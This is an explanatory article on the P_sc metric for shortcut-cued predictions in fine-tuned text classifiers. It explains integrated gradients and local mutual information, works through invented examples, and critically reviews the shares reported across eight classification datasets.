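# Measuring the share of a text classifier's predictions that are cued by shortcuts

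## What it means for a prediction to be cued by a shortcut

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels. In sentiment classification, the text might be a sentence from a film review and the labels "positive" and "negative". Other classifiers sort news stories by topic or flag toxic comments. In the years after 2018, researchers usually built classifiers by fine-tuning a pre-trained language model such as BERT or RoBERTa. A pre-trained language model is a neural network that has already learned general patterns of language from a very large body of text. Fine-tuning means training it a little further on texts that people have labelled for the task. The classifier outputs a probability for each label. Its prediction is the label with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

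Researchers score a classifier by comparing its predictions with the labels on texts held back from training. Accuracy is the fraction of predictions that are correct. It can be misleadingly high when one label is rare. If 5% of the comments on a site are toxic, a program that labels every comment harmless is 95% accurate. Researchers therefore often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For the toxic label, precision is the fraction of comments labelled toxic that are toxic, and recall is the fraction of toxic comments that are labelled toxic. The program that labels every comment harmless has an F1 of zero for the toxic label.

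Neither number shows how the classifier arrived at a label. It can reach the right label through a word or punctuation mark that merely happens to occur with that label in its training data. Several studies have tried to count how many of a model's predictions appear to be made this way. *The Reliability Paradox* (Bihani and Rayz, Purdue University, 2024 preprint) calls its version of this count P_sc.

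### Genuine cues and shortcuts

Bihani and Rayz illustrate the idea with two short texts: "This is awesome!", labeled positive, and "This is tragic...", labeled negative. Each contains two tokens (the words, word pieces and punctuation marks that a model takes as input) that could indicate the label. "Awesome" does so through its meaning, since a reviewer who writes it is praising something, unless they are being sarcastic. An exclamation mark only adds emphasis, and it can just as well appear in a negative review, such as "This is awful!" But if most positive reviews in a training set happen to contain exclamation marks, then "!" predicts the positive label in that set. The same can happen with "..." and the negative label.

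"Awesome" and "tragic" are genuine cues, features that predict the label because of what the text means. "!" and "..." are shortcuts, which predict the label in the training data but are not what the task is about, so they fail when the data change. Bihani and Rayz list all four tokens as shortcuts in their table, and note only in the accompanying text that a rule built on "!" generalises less well than one built on "awesome".

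In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) count a word as genuine, rather than spurious, if, all else being equal, one would expect it to be a determining factor in the choice of label. They fitted a simple classifier to film reviews and found that "spielberg" had a large positive weight, presumably because Steven Spielberg's films tend to get good reviews. "Seagal", after the martial-arts actor Steven Seagal, had a more negative weight than "failure". So you can't tell from the size of a word's weight whether the word is genuine. People seem to find the distinction fairly easy, at least for single words, since Wang and Culotta's two annotators agreed on 96% of them.

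It is harder to say whether a word such as "not" is a shortcut. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) gives an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. The premise is that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow". The correct label is contradiction, which nobody could work out if "not" were blanked out. The paper defines two probabilities to describe such cases. The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if something else replaced the word. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text with a different label would produce the label in question. An exclamation mark scores low on both. "Not" scores high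 on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a good classifier has to use it, and goes wrong only if it predicts contradiction whenever the word appears. The shortcut in such cases is that rule, so calling the word itself a shortcut is a simplification.

Researchers have not settled on one definition. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) notes that they often use "spurious correlation", the most common other name for a shortcut, without formally defining it. In their influential paper *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues concede that the intended solution to a task is "in the eye of the beholder".

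### Why ordinary test accuracy hides a shortcut

Researchers normally make a test set by splitting one collection of labelled texts at random, so the test set has the same accidental patterns as the training set. Suppose 90% of the positive reviews in a collection contain an exclamation mark and 10% of the negative ones do. A rule that ignores the words and predicts positive only when a review contains "!" will be about 90% accurate on the test set. On a website where exclamation marks are equally common in positive and negative reviews, and half the reviews are positive, the same rule will be 50% accurate.

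Real classifiers combine such a mark with everything else in the text, and the combination can pay off on the original data. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, work out how much weight the shortcut should get. They assume that the shortcut and the meaningful content are independent once the label is fixed, and that the model has learned the training distribution perfectly. The model's log-odds for the positive label are then the log-odds that the content alone would justify, plus a constant:

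log [ P(shortcut | positive) / P(shortcut | negative) ]

With the invented figures above, the ratio is 90% to 10%, so an exclamation mark multiplies the odds of "positive" by nine. If the wording of a mild complaint alone gives it a 20% chance of being positive, or odds of 1 to 4, adding an exclamation mark raises the odds to 9 to 4, or about 69%, and flips the label. This calculation is correct for this collection, and a model that didn't use the exclamation mark would score worse on the random test set. A high test score therefore cannot rule out a shortcut.

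Geirhos and colleagues show the same thing with a toy network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. It had learned to classify by location, and nothing in its training data indicated that it should use shape instead.

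In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) inserted the word "honestly" into comments with four emotion labels. They added it to none of the neutral comments, all of the excited ones, and some of those labelled amusement or joy, at rates in between. BERT, fine-tuned on these comments, was 91.4% accurate on test comments with the same pattern and 20.3% accurate when the researchers reversed it. The first test alone would not have shown that BERT was relying on "honestly". The effect was smaller on five-star Yelp reviews, where accuracy fell from 63.4% to 36.4%.

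Wang and Culotta partly avoid this problem without collecting new data. They divide an ordinary test set into texts where the suspect word helps (positive sentences with "spielberg") and texts where it misleads (negative sentences with "spielberg"), and measure accuracy on each group. But this method requires already knowing which word to suspect.

### Association, attributed use and causal dependence

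The claim that a shortcut drove a prediction can mean any of three things, and each requires very different evidence.

The weakest claim is association, meaning that the text contains a word correlated with the predicted label in the training data. Checking this requires counting words but not access to the model. Attributed use is the claim that the model gave the word weight in this prediction. The evidence comes from an attribution method, which scores each token's contribution. Causal dependence is the claim that the prediction would have been different without the word. Testing this requires editing the text and running the model again.

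A small example shows how these differ. Imagine three classifiers that read "This is awesome!". Each adds up its weights for the tokens it finds and predicts positive if the total is at least 0.5. In the training data of all three, "!" is associated with the positive label. The weights for classifier B come from a three-feature model in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal and Tan, 2020). The words and the other two classifiers are made up for illustration.

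| Classifier | Weight of "awesome" | Weight of "!" | Weight of "This" | Total | Total without "!" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Classifiers A, B and C all predict positive. A shows only association, because the mark is in the text and correlates with the label, but A ignores it. B gives the mark some weight, so attributed use holds, but B still predicts positive when the mark is removed. Only C's prediction depends on the mark.

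Classifier B also shows why a single deletion can mislead, since one token can make up for the loss of another. Removing either "!" or "This" alone leaves the total at the threshold, so the label stays the same. Removing both lowers the total to 0.4 and flips the label. Removing "!" alone did lower the total, however, so a researcher who measures shifts in probability may find dependence where one who counts changed labels finds none.

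The gap between association and dependence also appears outside toy models. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) note that in MNLI, a large inference dataset, the odds of the contradiction label are 2.86 times as high with the word "never" as without it. They point out that this does not show whether BERT relies on the word. To test for reliance, they used language models to edit suspect features out of the texts and checked whether the classifier's probability for the associated label fell on average. Of ten features that had passed their statistical filters, nine passed this check for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, though both models had trained on the same data. On sentiment data, no features passed the check.

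Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) reached a similar view in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. A RoBERTa model given only the hypothesis correctly labeled 70% of SNLI, another inference dataset, so the hypotheses must contain clues to the label. But when the researchers rewrote premises to change the correct answer, a model given both sentences mostly predicted the new label. Its accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six kinds of label change, but 42% for the sixth, from neutral to entailment, so the title slightly overstates the result. A follow-up with more tasks, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that models given the full input may still rely on such patterns, depending on the task and the data.

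Attributing a prediction to a feature also does not establish that the prediction depends on that feature. Mothilal and Tan tested LIME and SHAP, two popular attribution methods, on models that predict income and credit outcomes. The features that these methods ranked highest were often neither necessary nor sufficient for the model's output. This result may not carry over from tables of personal details to text, or to other attribution methods, but *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) likewise reports that many common methods do not reliably identify necessary or sufficient features.

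A word can be important to a prediction because the prediction depends on it, or because the word is enough to produce the prediction by itself. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with the sentence "I hate women". A perfect hate-speech classifier should depend on the word "women", since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but it should not treat the word as enough by itself to produce the hateful label. A single importance score cannot express both facts. Causal dependence on a word is also not a fault in itself. A sentiment classifier's prediction should change, for example, when "awesome" is deleted from "This is awesome!" Showing that a shortcut drove a prediction therefore requires both evidence of dependence and a reason to think that the word, or the model's way of using it, is a shortcut.

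### Why researchers want a share, and what it takes to trust one

A list of shortcuts does not show how much they matter. "Spielberg" may strongly influence a sentiment classifier but appear in only a handful of reviews, while an exclamation mark may have a weak influence but appear in thousands. Ravuru and Srivastava's results identify features that BERT uses, but they do not give the fraction of BERT's predictions that involve at least one of them. Researchers can set such a fraction beside accuracy or compare it between models and tasks. This is the appeal of P_sc, which Bihani and Rayz describe as quantifying the extent to which a model relies on shortcuts.

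On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative, the share of predictions that P_sc counts as shortcut-cued runs from 83.8% to 88.9% across five models, and four of the five are close to 85%. P_sc combines word statistics with attributions and involves no edited texts, so it is evidence of association and attributed use. It does not establish that any of these predictions depends causally on a shortcut, or that a model would change most of its predictions if the shortcuts were removed.

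A reader would also need to know which words were eligible to count as shortcuts. If the list contains "awesome" as well as "!", much of the 85% could be predictions based on genuine cues. Bihani and Rayz acknowledge this problem for news topics, where "President" and "Minister" count as shortcuts for world news although they can be genuine cues. In an earlier survey, *Learning Shortcuts* (2024), they remark that most work in the area does not separate spurious tokens from genuine ones.

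A prediction cued by a shortcut can be right or wrong. Bihani and Rayz give an example of a wrong one, in which a classifier that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for labeled "What do bats eat?" as "description" instead of "entity". Many of the predictions that P_sc counts are correct, but the share alone does not show how many.

Text length also affects P_sc, which is based on the three tokens with the highest attributions. "This is awesome!" has four tokens, counting the exclamation mark, so any three of them must include "awesome" or "!". If both are on the list for the positive label and one match is enough, a positive prediction for this text counts as shortcut-cued however the model made it, and three tokens picked at random would give the same result. To judge whether 85% is high, a reader needs to know what share random picks would have produced on the same texts.

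## How the share is computed from token attributions and word statistics

To compute P_sc, Bihani and Rayz compare the tokens that contributed most to a prediction, according to an attribution method, with the words most strongly associated with the predicted label across the whole dataset. If the two lists overlap, the prediction counts as shortcut-cued.

Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) introduced this comparison in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (NLU is natural language understanding) to find training examples that might teach a model shortcuts. Shukla and Modi (2026) adapted it in *Calibration vs Decision Making* to Llama-3.1-8B, a generative language model, answering multiple-choice questions. The details differ between the papers, sometimes enough to change whether the prediction for a text counts as cued by a shortcut.

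In Bihani and Rayz's version, the steps are roughly these:

1. Run the classifier on a text and note the label it predicts.
2. Score every token in the text with integrated gradients (IG), and keep the k tokens with the highest scores. Here k is 3.
3. For each label, rank the words in the dataset by local mutual information (LMI), and keep the top 5%. These are the label's head words.
4. Check whether the k tokens include a head word of the predicted label. If they do, the prediction is shortcut-cued.
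5. Repeat for every text and work out the percentage:

P_sc = 100 × (number of shortcut-cued predictions) / (number of predictions)

If 170 out of 200 predictions are shortcut-cued, for example, P_sc is 85%.

### Scoring tokens with integrated gradients

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, which has 768 numbers in the standard version of BERT. The gradient measures how much the model's output for a label would change if one of those numbers changed slightly. Scoring tokens by their gradients fails when the output levels off.

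*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced IG, illustrates the problem with a model that has a single input, x. The output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a score based on it is also zero, even though only x could have raised the output. Text classifiers can have the same problem, since a probability already close to 100% has little room to rise.

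IG avoids this by averaging the gradient over a path from a baseline, which represents the absence of any input, to the real input:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i ] dα

In this formula, x is the real input, x_i is one of the numbers in it, and x′ is the baseline. F is the model's output for the label in question, and ∂F/∂x_i is its gradient with respect to x_i. The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole rise in the output. In general, the scores of all the x_i add up to the output on the real input minus the output on the baseline, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

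For text, they suggest a baseline embedding made up entirely of zeros, and Bihani and Rayz follow this. They also replace the integral with a sum over m steps, which a computer can calculate:

IG(S) = (S − S_b) · (1/m) Σ_{j=1}^{m} ∂M_y(S_b + (j/m)(S − S_b)) / ∂S

S stands for the embeddings of the text, S_b for the all-zero baseline, and M_y for the model's output for label y. The step counter j runs from 1 to m. The formula scales all the embeddings up from the baseline together, so halfway along the path every embedding is at half its full size. Bihani and Rayz describe each word as being added to the baseline, which sounds as if the words are added one at a time. Du and colleagues use 50 steps, as do Shukla and Modi.

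This calculation produces 768 scores for each token in BERT, but ranking the tokens requires a single score for each. Du and colleagues, like Bihani and Rayz, use the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared scores. Suppose that an embedding has only two numbers, with scores of 0.3 and −0.4. They add up to −0.1, so the token slightly lowered the output for the label. But the L2 norm is 0.5, the same as if both scores were positive. A token can therefore be among the top three because it counted strongly *against* the predicted label. The norms also don't add up to the change in the output, so completeness no longer holds for the scores that researchers use in the ranking.

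What a token's score means also depends on which embeddings the researchers apply IG to. Du and colleagues apply it only to the last part of their model, a small network that takes BERT's output for each token and produces the label. By then BERT has mixed information between the tokens, so its output for "!" partly reflects the other words in the sentence. A high score for "!" could therefore mean that the model used something else in the text. Shukla and Modi apply IG to the embeddings that enter the model, before any mixing. Bihani and Rayz refer to an "output embedding layer", so it is unclear which approach they took.

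There is also no proof that IG's way of dividing credit is the right one. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that IG was the only method of its type that treats interchangeable inputs equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, though they give other sets of conditions that do single IG out. Other reasonable methods can also disagree with IG. For example, if a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both, IG gives all the credit to the input of 1. Shapley-Shubik, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be added, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues describe preferring either answer as "somewhat subjective". The figures in a P_sc table depend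 on this sort of choice, though I suspect few readers would guess it.

### Ranking words by local mutual information

IG scores do not show whether a token has any association with the label in the dataset. Researchers measure that association separately, by counting words. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, used LMI to find telltale phrases in FEVER, a dataset of claims that a model has to check against written evidence. For a word w and a label y, the formula is:

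LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log [ p(y | w) / p(y) ]

The first factor, p(w, y), is the fraction of all word occurrences in the dataset that are occurrences of w in a text with label y. Inside the logarithm, p(y | w) is the fraction of w's occurrences that are in texts with label y, and p(y) is the same fraction for all words. The logarithm is positive if p(y | w) is greater than p(y), which means w is disproportionately common in texts with that label. It is zero if the two are equal and negative if p(y | w) is smaller.

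Take an invented collection of film reviews with 10,000 word occurrences, counting punctuation marks as words. Half of the occurrences are in positive reviews, so p(positive) is 0.5. With natural logarithms, three of the words score as follows for the positive label:

| Word | Occurrences | In positive reviews | p(w, y) | p(y \| w) | log [p(y \| w) / p(y)] | LMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "!" | 200 | 130 | 0.0130 | 0.65 | 0.262 | 0.0034 |
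| "awesome" | 20 | 19 | 0.0019 | 0.95 | 0.642 | 0.0012 |
| "the" | 600 | 306 | 0.0306 | 0.51 | 0.020 | 0.0006 |

"Awesome" is by far the best clue to the label, and its logarithm is more than twice that of the exclamation mark. But "!" has a higher LMI because it occurs almost seven times as often in positive reviews. It would still outrank "awesome" if only 112 of its 200 occurrences (56%) were in positive reviews. Even if all 20 occurrences of "awesome" were in positive reviews, its LMI would be only 0.0014, still below the actual LMI of "!".

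The word "the" occurs six more times in positive reviews than an even split would give, a difference that could arise by luck. Yet a word that appears only in positive reviews would need nine occurrences to score higher. Most words in a collection this small occur fewer than nine times, so "the" could plausibly end up among the head words for "positive".

Schuster and colleagues wanted to explain why a BERT model that saw only the claims, without the evidence, labelled 61.7% of them correctly, when always guessing one label would have achieved 33.3%. A phrase has to be common to explain much of that gap, so they wanted a score that favours frequent phrases. Ranking by p(y | w) gives a perfect score to any word that occurs only once, in a text with label y, though such a word doesn't help a model classify the rest of the dataset. The top phrase for refuted claims by their score was "did not",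 and 83% of its occurrences in the training data were in such claims.

The same bias toward frequent phrases produces odd rankings in real data. For refuted claims in FEVER, "to be" ranks above "unable to", although 50% of the occurrences of "to be" are in refuted claims, compared with 88% for "unable to". One of the FEVER lists in *FaVIQ* (2021), which introduced another fact-checking dataset, has "is a", "a film" and "of the" at the top. *AmbiFC* (2021), also on fact-checking, considers only word pairs with more than 50 occurrences, which excludes rare phrases but not common ones like these.

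Du and colleagues chose the 5% cut-off because they found that it captured most of the shortcut words in their data. They worked on fact-checking and natural language inference, where the head words were mostly function words, numbers, punctuation and negations, which they regard as carrying little information about the task. This is debatable for negations, which can decide whether one sentence contradicts another. The assumption that head words carry little information is much weaker for sentiment. If 2,000 different words occur in the invented reviews, each label has 100 head words, and "awesome" might well be one of them, even though it is a genuine cue.

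Shukla and Modi give a better argument for treating head words as shortcuts in their own dataset, TOFU, which consists of questions about fictitious authors. The words that matter for answering a question, such as an author's name or a book title, concern only one author, so they are unlikely to have high LMI across the dataset. This argument does not apply to film reviews or news stories, where the same meaningful words recur in many texts with the same label.

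Two of the formulas, as printed, also use the wrong divisor. Turning a count into the probability p(w, y) requires dividing by the total number of word occurrences, as Schuster and colleagues do. Du and colleagues cite their formula but define the divisor as the number of *unique* words in the training set. Bihani and Rayz divide by the vocabulary size for both p(w, y) and p(y).

Dividing by the 2,000 unique words instead of the 10,000 word occurrences would be harmless if done only for p(w, y), because every LMI score would be five times as large and the ranking would stay the same. Using the wrong divisor for p(y) is more serious. If count(y) means the number of word occurrences in texts with label y, then p(positive) would be 5,000 / 2,000, or 2.5, which cannot be a probability. The logarithm would be negative for every word, frequent words would get the most negative scores, and the ranking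 would change to "awesome", "!", "the". Words that occur only once would rank above all three.

This is probably an error in the notation rather than the calculation, because Bihani and Rayz's shortcuts for world news, "President" and "Minister", are the kind of fairly common words that the correct formula picks out. Confirming what they computed would require the code.

### Classifying one review by hand

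Suppose a classifier reads "The plot is thin but the cast shines!" and correctly predicts "positive". The attribution scores below are invented, and they have no sign because they are L2 norms. Assume that "!" and "the" are head words for the positive label, and that "shines" is too rare to be one.

| Token | Attribution | Head word for "positive"? |
|---|---|---|
| shines | 0.42 | No |
| thin | 0.31 | No |
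| ! | 0.12 | Yes |
| cast | 0.09 | No |
| but | 0.08 | No |
| plot | 0.05 | No |
| The | 0.03 | Yes |
| the | 0.02 | Yes |
| is | 0.02 | No |

The top three tokens are "shines", "thin" and "!", and only "!" is a head word. If one match is enough, the prediction counts as shortcut-cued, even though "shines" has more than three times the attribution of "!". "Thin" presumably counted against the positive label but is still in the top three.

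If all three tokens have to match, the prediction is not shortcut-cued. So which is it? Bihani and Rayz write that a prediction involves a shortcut if "the top-3 attributed tokens" also appear among the head words. Read literally, this might mean all of them. I think they meant any of them, for several reasons:

- They illustrate shortcuts with "This is awesome!", a text of four tokens, and list only "!" and "awesome". The top three tokens must include "This" or "is", so if all three had to match, the list of shortcuts should have included at least one of those words.
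- They plot predictions in just three groups: lexicon-cued, grammar-cued and "no shortcuts". If all three tokens had to match, a prediction with two matches would have to go under "no shortcuts", which would be a strange name for it.
- Du and colleagues, whose method they adopt, report how often "any one of the largest three" tokens is a head word.
- Shukla and Modi, who in turn follow Bihani and Rayz, explicitly require at least one match.

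None of this is conclusive, and the "This is awesome!" example may only illustrate the idea. But it would be odd for Bihani and Rayz to make such a large change to the method without mentioning it. The choice matters because "all" can only give a lower share than "any", and probably a far lower one.

### How the rule changed from paper to paper

The rule for a match has also changed in other ways. The last row of this table shows the result of applying each version to the review above, assuming the attributions stay the same.

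| | Du and colleagues | Bihani and Rayz | Shukla and Modi |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they classify | Training examples | Predictions | Predictions |
| Whose head words they use | The true label's | The predicted label's | The predicted label's |
| Number of top tokens (k) | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Matches needed | At least one | Probably at least one | At least one |
| Verdict on the review | No match | Shortcut-cued | Shortcut-cued |

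With k = 2, the exclamation mark falls just outside the top two tokens. With k = 10, the attributions make no difference, because the review has only nine tokens and all of them are compared with the head words. Any text of this length that contains "the" would count as shortcut-cued if the prediction was "positive". Shukla and Modi's prompts are much longer, since they contain a question and four possible answers, so the attributions still matter. Applying their rule to single sentences would mostly measure which words the sentences contain.

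The switch from the true label to the predicted one reflects a difference in purpose. Du and colleagues wanted a "shortcut degree" for each training example, rather than an estimate of the share, so that they could train a new model to be less confident about examples with strong shortcuts. The true label suits that purpose because the model learns from it. Bihani and Rayz wanted to describe a finished model's predictions, including the wrong ones. If a classifier labels a positive review negative because of the word "not", a comparison with the head words for "positive" would probably not reveal the reason.

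Du and colleagues' shortcut degree is the sum of two values, u and v, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The match gives u, which is 1 if either of the top two tokens is a head word and 0 otherwise. To get v, they compare the attributions after the first pass through the training data with those of the finished model. If the predicted label has changed, v is 0. Otherwise, v is the cosine similarity of the two sets of attributions, which is 1 when they have the same proportions. The idea is that models learn shortcuts early, so an example whose attributions hardly change afterwards probably contains one.

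They then use this degree, b, to soften the probabilities that the new model learns to imitate. They raise each of the old model's probabilities to the power 1 − b and rescale them to add up to 1. With two labels and b = 0.5, probabilities of 90% and 10% become 75% and 25%. If b is 1, the labels become equally likely.

The results give some support to treating a match as a sign of a shortcut. On a set of difficult inference examples, BERT's accuracy was 75.4% with ordinary training and 76.6% when Du and colleagues softened the probabilities using only the match. Accuracy fell to 73.7% when they used the full degree but shuffled it between examples, so which examples are softened seems to matter. The evidence is weaker on HANS, another inference test designed to catch models that use shortcuts. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 57.1% with the match alone and 58.0% with the full degree, but also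 to 55.3% with the shuffled degrees. More than half of the improvement therefore came from softening the probabilities, regardless of which examples had shortcuts.

Du and colleagues also report that BERT's accuracy rose quickly when it trained first on the half of the examples with the highest shortcut degrees. They take this as a sign that their measure is faithful. I find this less convincing, because v is high by definition for examples on which the model changed little after the first training pass, so the measure partly selects for examples that are easy to learn.

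Besides raising k, Shukla and Modi score tokens by their effect on the logit, the model's raw score for an answer before it becomes a probability. If the model splits a word into pieces, they give the word the piece score with the largest magnitude. Their paper describes the IG baseline as a random vector in one place and as all zeros in another, and these could produce different attributions. They recommend using P_sc to compare models, not as an absolute measure of reliance on shortcuts. This is sensible because many of the choices described so far could change the number. For the same reason, shares from papers that use different rules are not comparable.

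### Lexicon-cued and grammar-cued predictions

Bihani and Rayz divide shortcut-cued predictions into two groups, using a distinction between vocabulary and grammar that they take from the linguist Noam Chomsky. A prediction is lexicon-cued if the matched tokens include at least one content word, such as "awesome" or "President". It is grammar-cued if the matched tokens are all function words, such as "the" and "but", or punctuation. Predictions without a match belong to neither group.

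The positive prediction for "The plot is thin but the cast shines!" is grammar-cued because the exclamation mark is the only match among its top three tokens. Suppose the review instead ends with "the cast is awesome!", its top three tokens are "awesome", "thin" and "!", and "awesome" is a head word. There are now two matches, and the prediction is lexicon-cued. One matching content word is enough to make a prediction lexicon-cued, whatever else matches, even if the exclamation mark contributed as much as before or more than "awesome" did.

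This makes the division lopsided, because the lexicon-cued group can include predictions that rely heavily on punctuation. The size of the grammar-cued group therefore understates how often function words and punctuation match. The division also depends on k. Comparing more tokens can turn a grammar-cued prediction into a lexicon-cued one if the added tokens include a content word, but never the reverse.

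Models such as BERT split rare words into smaller units, and Bihani and Rayz place predictions that rely only on "punctuation, stopwords, or sub-words" in the grammatical category. (Stopwords are very common words, mostly function words.) So a rare adjective with a clear meaning might count as grammar just because the model's vocabulary doesn't contain the whole word.

Bihani and Rayz introduce the two groups because they expect rules based on content words to generalise better. That expectation is reasonable for "awesome" and "!", but the groups do not match the division between genuine cues and shortcuts. For example, a positive prediction that relies on "Spielberg" would be lexicon-cued if the name were a head word, although a director's name is not an opinion about the film.

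The reverse can happen in TREC, a dataset of questions sorted by the kind of answer they need. Bihani and Rayz give "What are spider veins ?" as an example of a grammar-cued prediction from this dataset. Question words count as function words, but some are very good evidence of the kind of answer needed. "Who" normally indicates a person and "where" a place, so a classifier that ignored them would perform worse.

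## Measured shares across eight classification tasks

Bihani and Rayz presented their study in January 2025 at HICSS, an annual system sciences conference in Hawaii. They fine-tuned five pre-trained models on each of eight datasets and computed the share P_sc for each of the forty combinations.

The models date from 2018 to 2020, and BERT is the oldest. RoBERTa has nearly the same design, but its developers trained it for longer and on more text. DeBERTa represents a word's content and position separately, and ALBERT saves memory by reusing weights in every layer. BART learned by reconstructing passages that its developers had garbled. Bihani and Rayz chose BERT and RoBERTa to compare their results with earlier work on calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), and added the other three because they were newer or had particular strengths, such as BART's handling of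 noisy text.

They trained all five the same way, with an initial learning rate of 0.00001, batches of 32 texts and at most three epochs (passes through the training data). They write that their results are averages over five runs per task.

Four of the datasets come from TweetEval, a collection of classification tasks on Twitter posts. The other four are SST-2, which contains sentences from film reviews, and one dataset each of news stories, questions, and example sentences from linguistics. The means below are unweighted averages of the five models' shares.

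| Dataset | What the classifier has to decide | Mean P_sc (%) | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Which of four topics a news story belongs to | 95.4 | 92.11 (ALBERT) | 97.20 (BERT) |
| Hate | Whether a tweet is hateful towards women or immigrants | 93.7 | 91.55 (RoBERTa) | 95.39 (BERT) |
| TREC | Which of six kinds of answer a question calls for | 92.4 | 84.52 (RoBERTa) | 97.40 (BERT) |
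| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 85.4 | 83.83 (BART) | 88.88 (BERT) |
| Irony | Whether a tweet is ironic | 78.7 | 71.68 (BERT) | 86.10 (DeBERTa) |
| Sentiment | Whether a tweet is positive, negative or neutral | 78.1 | 72.92 (RoBERTa) | 84.79 (ALBERT) |
| Emotion | Which of four emotions a tweet expresses | 74.4 | 68.47 (BART) | 79.38 (ALBERT) |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable | 57.0 | 51.29 (ALBERT) | 66.73 (BERT) |

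All five models have their lowest share on CoLA and their highest on AG News or TREC. The share seems to depend more on the dataset than on the model, since the means differ by 38 points between the highest and lowest datasets, while the largest gap between two models on the same dataset is about 15 points.

The order of the tasks in the middle of the table varies much more from model to model. For example, DeBERTa's share is higher on Irony than on SST-2, while BERT's is 17 points lower. A reader could reasonably conclude that P_sc is high for news topics and low for grammatical acceptability, but not that irony detection involves more shortcuts than emotion classification. Bihani and Rayz also describe all forty shares as above chance because they exceed 50%, but that benchmark doesn't account for how many head words the texts contain.

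### One figure appears twice

RoBERTa's measured share is 84.52% on both SST-2 and TREC. Some arithmetic suggests that the repeated figure is a copying error, though it could be a coincidence.

The standard TREC test set has 500 questions, so a share from a single run must be a multiple of 0.2%. The shares for ALBERT (93.60%, or 468 questions), BART (91.20%, or 456), BERT (97.40%, or 487) and DeBERTa (95.20%, or 476) all meet this condition. RoBERTa's 84.52% does not, because it would be 422.6 questions. It does equal 737 of the 872 sentences in the standard SST-2 validation set, so somebody probably copied an SST-2 figure into the TREC column by mistake.

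Leaving RoBERTa out raises the TREC mean from 92.4% to 94.4%, which moves TREC above Hate. It also raises the bottom of the TREC range from 84.5% to 91.2%.

The same check casts some doubt on whether the shares are averages over five runs. Such an average usually doesn't correspond to a whole number of texts. Yet apart from the suspect figure, the other 24 shares on TREC, SST-2, CoLA, Irony and Emotion all match a whole number of texts in the standard evaluation set, to the two decimal places in the table. Most likely, Bihani and Rayz averaged their other results over five runs but computed P_sc for only one run of each model.

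If so, the table doesn't show how much a share varies between training runs of the same model. The shares also have sampling error. A share of about 79% from the 784 tweets in the Irony test set has a 95% margin of roughly three percentage points either way, and the margin for TREC is a little over two points. The order of the top three datasets therefore means very little.

### Why the shares might differ between tasks

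Bihani and Rayz attribute the differences to how the language varies within each dataset. They argue that words in CoLA appear in a wide range of contexts, and that no particular topics or sentence patterns go with one of the labels. AG News, Hate and TREC contain cues that recur from text to text. For example, world news stories in AG News often mention presidents and ministers, and each type of question in TREC tends to begin with its own question words.

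This description of the datasets is plausible. Two words in the wrong order can make a sentence unacceptable, and no single word would reveal that. But it is less clear how the description explains P_sc. The head words are always the top 5% of words for a label, however weak their association with it, so weak associations in CoLA would not by themselves make the list shorter.

Repetition could still raise the share in AG News and TREC in two ways. The models may have learned to rely on the recurring words, which is what Bihani and Rayz have in mind. Or the recurring words may appear in more of the texts, making any three tokens more likely to include one. Both would produce a high P_sc, and the table doesn't distinguish between them.

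The study also cannot separate repetition from the other differences between the datasets, because it is observational. Bihani and Rayz used existing datasets and did not vary one property while holding the others constant. A news story in AG News is several times as long as a question in TREC. CoLA has two labels and TREC has six. Vocabulary size, which determines how many words are in the top 5%, also differs. With eight datasets and at least three differences besides repetition, several explanations could fit the ranking equally well.

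The four TweetEval datasets allow a somewhat fairer comparison, because they all consist of tweets. Among them, Hate has the highest mean, 15 points above Irony, the next highest, so short, informal text does not by itself determine the share. The Hate tweets cover a narrow range of subjects and presumably repeat more of the same words. This fits Bihani and Rayz's explanation, but one comparison is weak evidence for it.

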